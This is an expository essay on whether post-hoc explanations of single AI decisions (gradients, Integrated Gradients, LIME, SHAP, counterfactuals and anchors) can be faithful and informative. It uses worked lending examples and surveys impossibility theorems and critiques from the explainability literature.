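# Can explanations of single AI decisions be faithful when nobody understands the whole model?

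## What a per-decision explanation claims about a model

A machine-learning model is a function that a computer has fitted to data. It takes an input, such as a loan application or a chest X-ray, and returns an output, such as a score or a label. Banks, hospitals and courts use these models when making decisions about people. Some models are short enough to read. Others, especially neural networks, combine so many numbers in so many steps that nobody, including the engineers who trained them, can describe the whole function in terms a person would understand.

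Explainable AI is the field that tries to give people usable reasons for what models do. According to *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), researchers used to call a model interpretable when someone could sum up its behaviour as a whole. Newer methods try to sum up a single prediction. A global account describes how a model behaves or computes over all its inputs. A per-decision explanation, which the literature usually calls a local explanation, states why the model gave a particular output for a particular input.

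Decision trees, which sort an input through a series of yes-or-no tests, show how much explaining one prediction can differ from understanding the whole model. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) points out that a person can understand the whole of a small tree, which explains every prediction it makes. A large tree may be too big for anyone to understand, but if no path through it is very long, the few tests between the root and one leaf completely explain a single prediction.

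A neural network has no such path to read off, so researchers use a separate procedure to explain its decisions afterwards. The results are called post-hoc explanations. Can such an explanation be true of the model, and can anyone know that it is, when nobody has a faithful account of the whole model? That depends a good deal on what the explanation claims, and the common methods produce explanations that make quite different claims.

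### A lender with a short rule

A small example helps distinguish the claims. A lender approves an application if income is high and either debt is low or job history is long. Three yes-or-no features give eight possible profiles, and the rule approves three of them. One applicant has a high income, low debt and a short job history, so the lender approves her.

The lender would have rejected her if her income had been low or if her debt had been high. Either change alone is a counterfactual explanation, meaning a change to the input that would have changed the model's output. A longer job history would have made no difference. High income and low debt together guarantee approval whatever the job history, and researchers call such a set of features a sufficient reason. Neither feature is enough alone, since the lender rejects applicants with high income, high debt and a short job history,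 and rejects everyone with a low income.

### How four methods produce their numbers

Most of the research concerns a third format, feature attribution, where four methods dominate. This format gives each input feature a number for its share in one output.

The simplest per-decision explanation uses the gradient. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009) defined the explanation of a classified point as the gradient of the model's probability function at that point. For each feature, the gradient gives the rate at which the probability changes when only that feature changes by a tiny amount. If the rate has a large absolute value, the output is sensitive to that feature at that point, and the sign shows whether increasing the feature raises or lowers the probability. For images, researchers shade each pixel by the size of its rate and call the picture a saliency map.

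Gradients can miss a feature that plainly mattered. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable network whose output climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the method gives x no credit, although x is the only input there is. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline input x′ that stands for "nothing there", such as a black image. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input x, adds up the gradients on the way, and multiplies by the distance each feature has travelled:

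IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the flat example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the trip from 0 to 2 and 0 for the rest, so the integral is ½ and the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, the whole change. In general, the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output at the input and at the baseline, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. They also argued that Integrated Gradients is the only method in its family that treats interchangeable features alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and offers four sets of axioms under which the method is unique.

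LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) needs no gradients and works on any model that one can run. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed it. For a text classifier it goes like this:

1. Describe the document by which words are present, whatever the model itself uses as features.
2. Make several thousand altered copies, each with a random selection of the words deleted, and run the model on every copy.
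3. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original, with a weight that falls off as exp(−D²/σ²) for distance D and a chosen width σ.
4. Fit a linear model with at most K words to those weighted results, and report its coefficients.

The linear model is a surrogate, a simple model fitted to imitate a complex one, in this case only near one input. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. For one post, the highest-ranked words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. The per-decision explanation succeeded here because it led to a fact about the data that anyone could check by counting.

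SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows a formula that game theorists use to split a payoff among players. Imagine that someone learns the applicant's features one at a time. Before learning any, the best guess at the output is its average over the population, which for the lender is 3/8. Each newly learned feature moves the expected output, and the last one brings it to the actual output, 1. Since the size of each move depends on what one already knows, SHAP averages over every order. In symbols, with v(S) for the expected output when one knows only the features in S, and n for the number of features:

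φᵢ = Σ over sets S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

For the approved applicant, with all eight profiles equally likely, the six orders give these moves:

| Order of learning | Income | Debt | Job history |
|---|---|---|---|
| income, debt, job history | +3/8 | +1/4 | 0 |
| income, job history, debt | +3/8 | +1/2 | −1/4 |
| debt, income, job history | +1/2 | +1/8 | 0 |
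| debt, job history, income | +1/2 | +1/8 | 0 |
| job history, income, debt | +1/4 | +1/2 | −1/8 |
| job history, debt, income | +1/2 | +1/4 | −1/8 |
| Average (SHAP value) | 5/12 | 7/24 | −1/12 |

The averages sum to 5/8, which is 1 − 3/8. Job history gets a negative number because a short history is a bad sign when the debt is unknown. But a longer history would not have improved this applicant's result. A loan officer who told her that her job history "counted against her" would be right about the arithmetic but would probably mislead her.

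The numbers also depend on the population. Suppose every applicant this lender sees has a high income, with the other two features distributed as before. The same rule then gives the same applicant 0 for income, 3/8 for debt and −1/8 for job history. The numbers can also change with the method of averaging over unknown features. One version uses only people who resemble the applicant in the known features, while another draws the unknown features from the whole population, regardless of the known ones. The two agree in the loan example because its features are independent. Otherwise, the first version can give credit to a feature the model never uses, just because it is correlated with one the model does use.

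Lundberg and Lee proved that, for a given treatment of missing features, SHAP is the only additive attribution with three properties: the numbers add up to the output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's number never falls when its contribution to the model rises or stays the same. They also showed that LIME's regression returns exactly the SHAP values if its distance weights are replaced with a particular set of others. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example where Integrated Gradients and the Shapley average disagree. The output is the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated Gradients credits the whole change to the first number, because it is the smaller one all along the straight line from baseline to input. The Shapley average credits each number with half the change. Both attributions add up correctly, and Sundararajan and colleagues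 concede that preferring either is somewhat subjective, so SHAP's uniqueness under Lundberg and Lee's conditions doesn't make it the one correct attribution.

### Four kinds of claim, and what would make each false

A counterfactual is a claim about how the model treats one other input. "With high debt she would have been refused" is false if the model approves that profile, so running the model once is enough to check it. Dasgupta and colleagues define the counterfactual as the closest input with the opposite label, which adds the claim that no nearer input flips the result. One counterexample refutes that claim, but confirming that there is none may take a very long search.

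An explanation from gradients or LIME is a claim that the model behaves roughly like a particular linear function near the input. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) formally requires a simple model with low error on all inputs within a stated distance r of the one in question. The claim is false if the error within that distance exceeds the stated limit. When no distance is stated, it is hard to say what would refute the claim, and Dasgupta and colleagues note that attribution methods sometimes leave the region unspecified. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight popular methods, including all four above, fit a linear function to the model and differ only in the neighbourhood and in how they measure error. For the plain gradient, the neighbourhood shrinks to a point. For Integrated Gradients, it is the line from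 the baseline to the input. For SHAP's regression version, it is all combinations of present and absent features, many of which are not near the original input in the ordinary sense.

A sufficient reason covers all inputs that share some features, however different they are otherwise. "High income and low debt secure approval" is false if the lender refuses even one applicant who has both. Dasgupta and colleagues give the example of a landscape classifier. If "contains a zebra" is the reason it labels one photograph savannah, then it should give every photograph with a zebra that label, including those for which it would have given a baobab tree as the reason. In a softer version, most inputs that share the features get the same result. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026), for example, describes a loan model that will likely make the same decision for anyone with the same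 income, regardless of age. This kind of claim is false only if exceptions occur more often than the stated rate.

Other explanations make claims about the process that produced the output. A reasoning trace, the text a language model writes while working towards an answer, makes such a claim if it is read as a record of how the model reached that answer. So does an attribution graph, a diagram of the internal features and connections that led to one output. These claims can be false even when every prediction one could draw from them is correct. Suppose one programmer writes the lender's rule as a program that tests income, then debt and job history, and another stores the eight answers in a table. Both programs give the same answer for every profile, but the explanation "it checked the income first" is true of only one of them.

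None of the four attribution methods can distinguish those programs when it treats the model as a function from inputs to outputs. Sundararajan and colleagues require that two networks with the same outputs for every input get the same attributions, however differently they compute those outputs. This requirement is sensible for a method of dividing credit, but it means the attributions carry no information about the network's process. People very easily mistake them for descriptions of that process. A textbook, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), correctly defines the bright pixels of a saliency map as those where a small change would most change the prediction, but in the same sentence describes them as pixels the network is "looking at".

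### Faithful, plausible and correct

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it is true of the model it describes, and plausible to the degree that it convinces people. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that researchers kept confusing the two and that this is dangerous. Their example is a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that does not reflect how the model reached that prediction.

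An explanation can help users without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever a text classifier is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights bore no relation to how the classifier worked. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in evaluating faithfulness, since people who could judge it would already understand the model and need no explanation. That seems right about judging by eye, but it would be too strong as a claim about checking in general, because a person who doesn't understand a model at all can still run it on the profile given in a counterfactual explanation.

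Faithfulness is also separate from whether the model is good. A faithful explanation of the newsgroup classifier, for example, has to mention "Posting". Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, distinguish how well an explanation matches the model from how well the model's predictions match the world. They argue that even a perfect match in both would not show that the model works the way the world does.

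Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests of faithfulness rest on three assumptions: that two models make the same predictions only if they reason the same way, that a model treats similar inputs similarly only if its reasoning on them is similar, and that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another. They did not endorse these assumptions. The lender's rule contradicts the first, because the test sequence and the lookup table make the same predictions through different computations, and the third, because the value of low debt depends entirely on the income. They argue that such counterexamples are so easy to find that showing a method to be "not faithful" in the strict sense achieves little. They propose measuring degrees of faithfulness instead, for particular tasks, regions of the input space, or even single inputs.

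### Knowing the whole model

People who say that "nobody understands the whole model" can mean four different things, and a model can be understood in one sense but not another.

- Whole-model access is the ability to run or compute over the complete model, whether or not anyone understands it. The SHAP values above required it, because someone had to evaluate the rule on all eight profiles. With fifty yes-or-no features there would be about 10¹⁵ profiles, and access would no longer mean trying them all.
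- One may know a single general property, such as smoothness, a limit on how fast the output can change as the input changes. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, argue that many local explanations tell their reader nothing substantial unless some such property comes with them.
- One may have measured how reliable the model's explanations are over many cases. Dasgupta and colleagues supply estimators for this, with the warning that the answer belongs to a population: an explanation of an animal recogniser may safely ignore marsupials in North America but not in Australia.
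- Finally, one may have an account of the model that a person can understand.

A bank has access to its own neural network and can measure its explanations on last year's applicants, but may still lack an understandable account of what the network does. For per-decision explanations, it matters whether access, a known property or a measured record can substitute for that account.

### Does a faithful explanation have to be the whole model?

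Ribeiro and colleagues thought that much could be explained without understanding the whole model. They accepted that an explanation usually cannot be completely faithful unless it is a complete description of the model, so they asked for local fidelity, which means that the explanation must match the model's behaviour near the input. A complicated function may be nearly linear in a small region, just as a winding coast is nearly straight over a hundred metres. They acknowledged that a linear explanation may not be faithful if the model is highly non-linear even near the input, and they suggested estimating the fit on the sampled copies of the input and showing the estimate to the user.

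Rudin (2018) drew the opposite conclusion in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, writing that "Explanations must be wrong." She uses "explanation" to mean a second model built to replicate most of the first model's behaviour. If it replicated everything, it would equal the original and could replace it, so the original would have been interpretable all along. An explanation of a true black box must therefore differ from it somewhere, and nobody can tell in advance where. If the explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time. For high-stakes decisions, Rudin prefers models that people can read from the start, and she argues that these are often just as accurate on structured data.

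This argument is a proof only against explanations that claim to stand in for the model everywhere. An explanation can be perfectly faithful for some inputs without describing what the model does with the rest. For example, "High income and low debt secure approval" is exactly true of the lender's rule, but it fixes the answer for only two of the eight profiles. The other six are left open, so the statement is true of 2⁶ = 64 different lending rules.

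In an appendix to her paper, Rudin describes a credit model made of hundreds of alternative grounds for refusal, each a short list of conditions. The whole model might fill several pages, but the bank can show a refused client the one ground that applied to her, such as a recent delinquency together with a high share of delinquent trades. The model would refuse anyone who met those conditions, whatever else was in their file. A large decision tree with short paths can be explained in the same way. In both cases, the model's structure specifies which inputs the explanation covers and guarantees that it holds for all of them. With a neural network, someone has to find that region of inputs and then show that the explanation holds throughout it.

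Much of Rudin's argument still applies to local explanations. A linear explanation of a curved function is wrong somewhere inside its own neighbourhood, if only slightly, and the error can be larger outside it. Han and colleagues proved that for any explanation that fits well in one neighbourhood, there is another where its error is at least as large as the distance between the model and the closest function of the simple kind used to explain it. A user who receives the coefficients without the neighbourhood cannot know whether an input falls inside it. Combining explanations of small regions does not help, because a set of exact explanations that covered every input would reproduce the model, and Rudin's argument would apply to the set. Günther and colleagues conjecture something similar, that a function with useful local explanations at every point must already be simple.

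Rudin's other objection is that an explanation can match a model's outputs while using different features, and shrinking the region does not answer this. ProPublica journalists fitted a linear model that included race to the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that criminal history and age are correlated with race in the data, so a model that never uses race could produce the same pattern. She would call such results "summaries of predictions", a term that fits much of what attribution methods produce. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) responds that local explanations may complement global understanding, and calls for refining the methods and validating them systematically. This response is reasonable, but it depends on that validation.

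### Why measures of faithfulness disagree

There are many measures for validating an explanation. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) compared three common ones in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. Infidelity is the average squared error when the attribution numbers are used to predict how the model's score changes as the input is altered. Sufficiency is how far the score falls when only the features the explanation ranks highest are kept, and comprehensiveness is how far it falls when those features are removed. Lower values are better for infidelity and sufficiency, and higher values are better for comprehensiveness.

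They then built a model with four on-off features and a score of 20 when all four are on. Switching off one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three candidate explanations of that one output fare as follows, with the top two features of each used for the last two measures:

| Numbers given to features 1–4 | Top two | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
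|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each of the three measures ranks a different explanation first. The explanation that perfectly predicts the effect of changing any single feature ranks last on the other two measures. Feature 1 has a very large effect on the score when all the other features are present, but features 1 and 2 alone produce a score of only 1.

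Shanklin and colleagues trace the disagreement, which involves no measurement error, to three choices that the word "faithful" leaves open: what the explanation claims, which altered inputs to compare, and how to combine the results. A list of attribution numbers does not by itself settle what the explanation claims, because readers can take it as a forecast of what happens when each feature changes, as a ranking of the features, or as a way of picking out a set of them. The Shanklin analysis covers only tests that compare a model's outputs on different inputs, so claims about the process that produces those outputs would involve further choices.

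The lender's rule is a small example of the same conflict. Reversing either the applicant's income or her debt would turn her approval into a refusal, while reversing her job history would change nothing. The numbers 1, 1, 0 therefore predict the effect of each single change exactly and have an infidelity of 0. Her SHAP values score about 0.28 on the same test. But 1, 1, 0 adds up to 2, and her result exceeds the average by only 5/8, so those numbers don't divide up the output as SHAP values are meant to. Shanklin and colleagues would choose between the two based on what the explanation is for, and they try this approach on the notices that American lenders send to people they refuse. The numbers 1, 1, 0 are more useful to an applicant who wants to know what to change, or which entry in her file to check for a mistake.

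## Theorems on how much one explanation can reveal

An applicant given a list of attribution numbers will probably use it to decide what to change. She may try to raise her income because its number is positive and leave her job history alone because its number is zero. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked when these inferences are safe. Liu and colleagues made such an inference in a study of cancer trials that the paper cites, taking Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's hazard ratio, a measure of patient survival.

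### Predicting the effect of a change

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the inference as a statistical test. A user wants to know how a model's output responds when one feature changes slightly from its present value and the others stay fixed. She has two candidate answers, for example that the output rises or that it falls. She knows only the attribution numbers for one input and the class of functions the model belongs to. Her test can be any procedure that uses the numbers to choose an answer, including a randomized one.

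Specificity and sensitivity measure how good the test is. Specificity is the probability that the user keeps the first answer when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that she switches to the second answer when that one is true. Both are calculated for the worst case among the models in the class. A user who ignores the numbers and tosses a coin has a specificity and a sensitivity of 0.5, while one who always gives the second answer has a specificity of 0 and a sensitivity of 1. The two rates add up to 1 for anyone who guesses without using the numbers, so the numbers have helped only if the sum is greater than 1.

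The theorem covers every attribution method with two properties. The first is completeness, which now means that the features' numbers add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline. The second is linearity, which means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's number depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties, but the plain gradient is not complete.

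There are also two assumptions. The first is that the baseline includes some values outside the range of changes the user is asking about, as a black image or a population of applicants nearly always does. The second is that the class of models is rich enough to contain, for any model in it, others that behave the same way inside that range and continue outside it along any two linear pieces. ReLU networks, which compute piecewise linear functions, easily meet this second condition.

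Under these conditions, sensitivity and specificity add up to at most 1 for every possible test, so no way of reading the numbers is guaranteed to do better than random guessing.

An example with one feature and a baseline of 0 shows why. Completeness requires the attribution to equal the output at the input minus the output at 0. The functions f(x) = x and g(x) = 3x − 2x² are both 0 at the baseline and 1 at x = 1, so both get an attribution of 1 at that input. But the slope of f there is 1, while the slope of g is 3 − 4x, which is −1. Raising x to 1.1 increases f to 1.1 and decreases g to 0.88, so the same explanation fits two models that would lead to opposite advice about changing x.

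Bilodeau and colleagues extend this example to any behaviour and any number. They fix the model's behaviour near the input and the attribution it should get, then change the function further away until its baseline average produces that attribution. Linearity extends the construction to many features, because when a model uses only one feature, that feature must get the same attribution as it would if it were the only input. So for any two behaviours the user is trying to tell apart, there are models with those behaviours and identical attributions. This is a stronger result than showing that a short summary leaves something out.

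Asking only about small enough changes to the input lets the gradient distinguish models that respond to a feature from models that do not. This restriction does not help SHAP or Integrated Gradients, because their values still depend on the model's outputs at a distant baseline.

A worst-case theorem doesn't show how often attributions fail. Bilodeau and colleagues also give an average-case result for a family of very simple functions, axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn from a normal distribution. At x = 1, and for baselines where the average of xⁿ is between ½ and 1, any complete and linear attribution has the opposite sign from the slope for between a quarter and a half of the functions.

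### Eight datasets and a direct alternative

Real networks are trained, and training might favour models whose attributions are good guides. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. Five were tables (wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, protein location and the age of abalone) and three were image collections (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). For 20 test inputs per dataset, they computed attributions, then made 20 copies of each input with one feature shifted by up to 10% of its range in either direction. They ran the model on the copies to determine whether raising the feature gives a higher average output than lowering it, and whether the output varies with this feature more than it does in 80% of comparison cases.

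SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) did much better than guessing on some of the tabular datasets but not on others. On images, every method was close to guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues conjecture that the networks trained on tabular data were simple enough for the local slope to be a good guide to their behavior.

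The image test seems harsh, because each feature was a single pixel and people read saliency maps by region. The results on tabular data are harder to dismiss, because a refused applicant does want to know whether to raise or lower a single entry in the file.

For such questions, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct method of changing the feature and rerunning the model many times. To guarantee that this works, one must know a Lipschitz constant L for the model, meaning that the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input. Then, if the output moves noticeably at some point, it must also move noticeably over a stretch of known width around that point, and enough random trials will land there. For example, with ten features and a constant of 1, about 20,000 runs catch over 90% of the models in which a 5% change in the features can move the output by more than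 1%, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together.

The impossibility result for attributions still holds when every model in the class has a Lipschitz constant. So a user who knows the model's constant and can run it 20,000 times can answer a question that SHAP's numbers leave open, without understanding the model.

### Credit for features that change nothing

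In the loan example, job history had a SHAP value of −1/12, although changing it would alter nothing for this applicant. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, made a general objection out of mismatches like this. They call a feature relevant to a decision if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient reason, meaning one that would no longer be sufficient without any of its features. An equivalent test is whether the feature belongs to some minimal set of changes that would alter the output. The applicant's only minimal sufficient reason is her high income together with her low debt, so her job history is irrelevant, yet its score is not zero. Approximation is not to blame, since the objection concerns exact Shapley values. (The SHAP software fared worse still: in their experiments it almost never put the features in the same order as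 the exact values did.)

Job history at least ranks last among the applicant's three features. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example in which the ranking itself is backwards. The model has two on-off features:

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| on | on | 1 |
| on | off | 1 |
| off | on | 3/2 |
| off | off | −1/2 |

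Suppose both features are on. Feature 1 alone then determines the output, so switching feature 2 off would change nothing. If all four inputs are equally likely, the average output is 3/4. Learning that feature 1 is on raises the expected output from 3/4 to 1 if it comes first, and lowers it from 5/4 to 1 if it comes second. These changes average to 0, so feature 1 gets no credit. Learning that feature 2 is on raises the expected output from 3/4 to 5/4 if it comes first and doesn't change it if it comes second, so feature 2 gets 1/4, which is all the credit, even though it has no effect on the output here.

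The same failure occurs without jumps between on and off. The formula x₁ + (1 − x₁)(2x₂ − ½) matches the table at the corners and varies smoothly between them. If both features are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the SHAP values at (1, 1) are still 0 and 1/4. The gradient at that point is −½ for the first feature and 0 for the second, which correctly shows that only the first matters there. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) argues more generally that smoothness does not prevent these failures.

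Models with yes-or-no outputs can have the same problem. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, describe a model with four on-off features whose output is 1 only when the first is off and exactly one of the others is on. When all four are off, the output is 0. Switching on any one of the last three would change the output, but switching on the first would not. The exact Shapley values are 0.17 for the first feature and −0.12 for each of the others.

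They then checked all 65,534 non-constant yes-or-no functions of four such features. In 99.7% of the functions, an irrelevant feature gets a non-zero score for at least one input. In 62%, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one for at least one input, and in 1.9% an irrelevant feature ranks first. Counted by individual input instead of by function, the last two figures fall to about 10% and 0.16%. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, proved that functions with these faults exist for every number of features above two or three. Neither the proof nor the count shows how often a trained model has these faults, because training does not pick functions at random.

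A defender of SHAP can reply that −1/12 was never meant to measure relevance. It is the correct share under Lundberg and Lee's definition. Shapley's formula is guaranteed to give zero only to a feature that never changes the expected output, whichever other features are known, and job history does change it when the debt is unknown.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, anticipate the objection that the two measures may not be comparable. They answer that a feature one never needs to change to reverse a decision should count as having no importance, and that people who receive the scores will treat them as measures of importance. Marques-Silva and Huang also quote a 2010 paper by Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who presented as a virtue of Shapley values that they assign zero contribution to a feature with no influence on the prediction.

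Both sides have a point, because they are answering different questions. Most of the harm probably comes from labelling the scores "importance".

Létoffé and colleagues would keep Shapley's formula but apply it to a quantity built from sufficient reasons instead of the expected output. In the simplest version, a set of known features is worth 1 if it settles the decision and 0 if it does not. The applicant's scores then become ½ for income, ½ for debt and 0 for job history. This method requires establishing which sets of features settle the decision, which is a claim about every input that shares them.

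### What an explanation rules out

Günther and colleagues asked whether a reader learns anything from an explanation, in the paper they later retitled *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They assume the reader already knows that the model belongs to some class of functions and gave a certain output for one input. The explanation then rules out every function in the class for which it would have been wrong, and it is informative to the extent that this narrows the possibilities.

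When there are as few possible models as in the lender example, one explanation can reveal the whole model. Three yes-or-no features allow 256 lending rules. Learning that this applicant was approved leaves 128 of them, and adding the counterfactual "with high debt she would have been refused" leaves 64. Her three SHAP values leave exactly one, provided the reader knows that all eight profiles are equally common, because no other rule that approves her produces 5/12, 7/24 and −1/12.

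Counting does not work for continuous features, where the number of possible functions is infinite before and after. Günther and colleagues therefore use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of functions can fit pure noise. Draw n inputs from the population and toss a coin to label each one +1 or −1. Find the function in the set whose outputs agree best with those labels, record the level of agreement, and average over many draws. For a set of functions F, with labels σᵢ and inputs xᵢ:

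Rₙ(F) = E [ max over f in F of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

When outputs lie between −1 and 1, a set of functions that can fit any labels has complexity 1, and a set containing only one function has complexity 0. An explanation is informative if the set of functions consistent with both the output and the explanation has lower complexity than the set consistent with the output alone.

With refusal as −1, approval as +1 and a single draw (n = 1), the lender's rules have a complexity of 7/8 once the reader knows that the applicant was approved. The draw has a one-in-eight chance of landing on her profile, where the answer is now fixed and can't be chosen to match the coin. The counterfactual fixes the answer for a second profile and lowers the complexity to 6/8. If income were measured with unlimited precision, the draw would have zero chance of landing on the counterfactual input, so the counterfactual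 would still rule out some functions but would not lower the complexity.

An explanation can be faithful without being informative. For example, "The score was 0.7 because the score was 0.7" is perfectly faithful to the model but rules out nothing.

### Why common explanations can be uninformative

The gradient reveals nothing to a reader who knows only that the model is some differentiable function. Whichever function best fits the random labels can be altered in a tiny region around the explained input so that its slope there matches the given gradient. With probability 1, a small enough region contains none of the sampled points, so the altered function fits as well as the original. The same argument works for polynomials of any degree, and even for functions that always stay close to a straight line, if they may wiggle slightly around it.

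An ordinary counterfactual adds only one more point to fit. A flexible function can fit that point along with all the random ones, so the counterfactual is uninformative over continuous functions, differentiable functions and decision trees of any depth.

SHAP averages the model over large regions. But when features are continuous, the version that most software uses depends only on the function's overall average and its outputs at points that share at least one exact coordinate with the input being explained. Randomly drawn points almost never share one, so a tree of unlimited depth can fit the random labels in tiny leaves that avoid those coordinates and still have the required SHAP values. Günther and colleagues prove the same for sums of single-feature functions, where SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly, if those functions can be arbitrarily jagged.

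An anchor is a rule, such as "income above 50,000 and debt below 10,000", together with its precision, which is the share of inputs satisfying the rule that get the same label as the input being explained. Even if the precision is 99%, a deep enough tree can place the remaining 1% wherever needed to match the random labels, so the anchor is uninformative too.

Günther and colleagues assume that the provider calculates each explanation exactly, so their results don't depend on bad faith or careless computation. They add that collecting more explanations does not help if each one is uninformative. This adds to the difficulties that Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg found in auditing explanations.

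### Properties that restore information

The reader can learn something from all of these explanations if she already knows enough about the model.

| Explanation | Uninformative over | Informative over |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | all differentiable functions; polynomials of any degree | functions with limits on both the gradient and how fast it changes; polynomials with limited degree and coefficients |
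| Counterfactual that names some input with another label | continuous functions; differentiable functions; trees of any depth | trees of limited depth; functions with a known Lipschitz constant, if the reader also gets the output at the counterfactual |
| SHAP | trees of any depth | trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | trees of any depth | trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision of 100% | | trees of any depth |
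| Counterfactual with a guarantee that no nearer input changes the label | | continuous functions; differentiable functions; trees of any depth |

The gradient is one example of how such a property helps. If the slope can change no faster than a known limit β, a step of size d changes the output by the slope times d, give or take at most βd²/2. With a slope of 2 and β = 4, a step of 0.1 raises the output by between 0.18 and 0.22. A step of 1 changes it by anything from 0 to 4, a range so wide that it is nearly useless. Without β, the reader cannot work out a range from the slope for any step, however small. A limit on the slope itself is not enough, because the slope could still change completely just beyond the explained input.

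This also explains how Bilodeau and colleagues can call the gradient reliable for small enough changes while Günther and colleagues call it uninformative. The reader has to know how small the changes must be, and that depends on the curvature.

The provider can also attach the missing fact to the explanation. Günther and colleagues define a locally stable explanation as one with a radius and a guarantee that explanations vary only slowly within it. A locally stable gradient is informative over all functions with a limit on their gradient, including those that bend sharply elsewhere. The strong results in the last two rows of the table also depend on a guarantee over a region. A perfect anchor covers every input in a box, up to exceptions of probability zero, and a counterfactual with the guarantee covers every input within a certain distance. Günther and colleagues observe that practical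 counterfactual software provides no such guarantee. It searches for a nearby input with another label and stops when it finds one.

The definition of "informative" is easy to satisfy, however, because it does not specify what the reader learns or how she could extract it. The SHAP values of 0 and 1/4 in the smooth two-feature example may rule out many functions, but they will still mislead anyone who uses them to judge which feature matters at that point.

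### The simplicity conjecture

Günther and colleagues present their theorems as a first version of their broader conjecture that only simple functions have useful local explanations at every input. If this is right, explanation methods work at every input only for simple functions, which people least need explained.

They have proved something narrower. For each of several kinds of explanation, they identify some large classes of functions over which it is uninformative and some smaller classes over which it is informative. The results don't share a single notion of simplicity. The functions that wiggle around a straight line are simple by most standards, but the gradient is uninformative for them.

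Günther and colleagues' result on perfect anchors also means that "useful" has to be stronger than "informative". The path to a leaf of a decision tree is a perfect anchor, and it is informative even if the reader knows nothing about the tree's depth. A tree with a million leaves therefore has an informative explanation at almost every input, without being simple. Each of those explanations may cover a tiny fraction of the inputs, which suggests that the conjecture should be about how much an explanation reveals. Günther and colleagues leave measuring that amount to future work, so for now the conjecture is a plausible generalisation from the theorems.

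### When the inputs change

An explanation that covers too little can also fail when the population shifts. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (Li, 2026) proves a theorem about explanations that act as stand-ins for the model, producing their own prediction for every input. Suppose the stand-in's average error is within a small amount ε₀ of the model's on the original data, but exceeds the model's by at least δ on some group of inputs. If the population then shifts so that a share λ of new cases comes from that group and the rest are drawn as before, the stand-in's average error exceeds the model's by at least λδ − ε₀. The model's own average error changes by at most λ times the largest possible error.

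In Rudin's example, an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time. If a fifth of new applicants are the kind on which the two disagree, and the rest are like the old applicants, disagreement rises from 10% to 28%, even though neither the model nor the explanation has changed.

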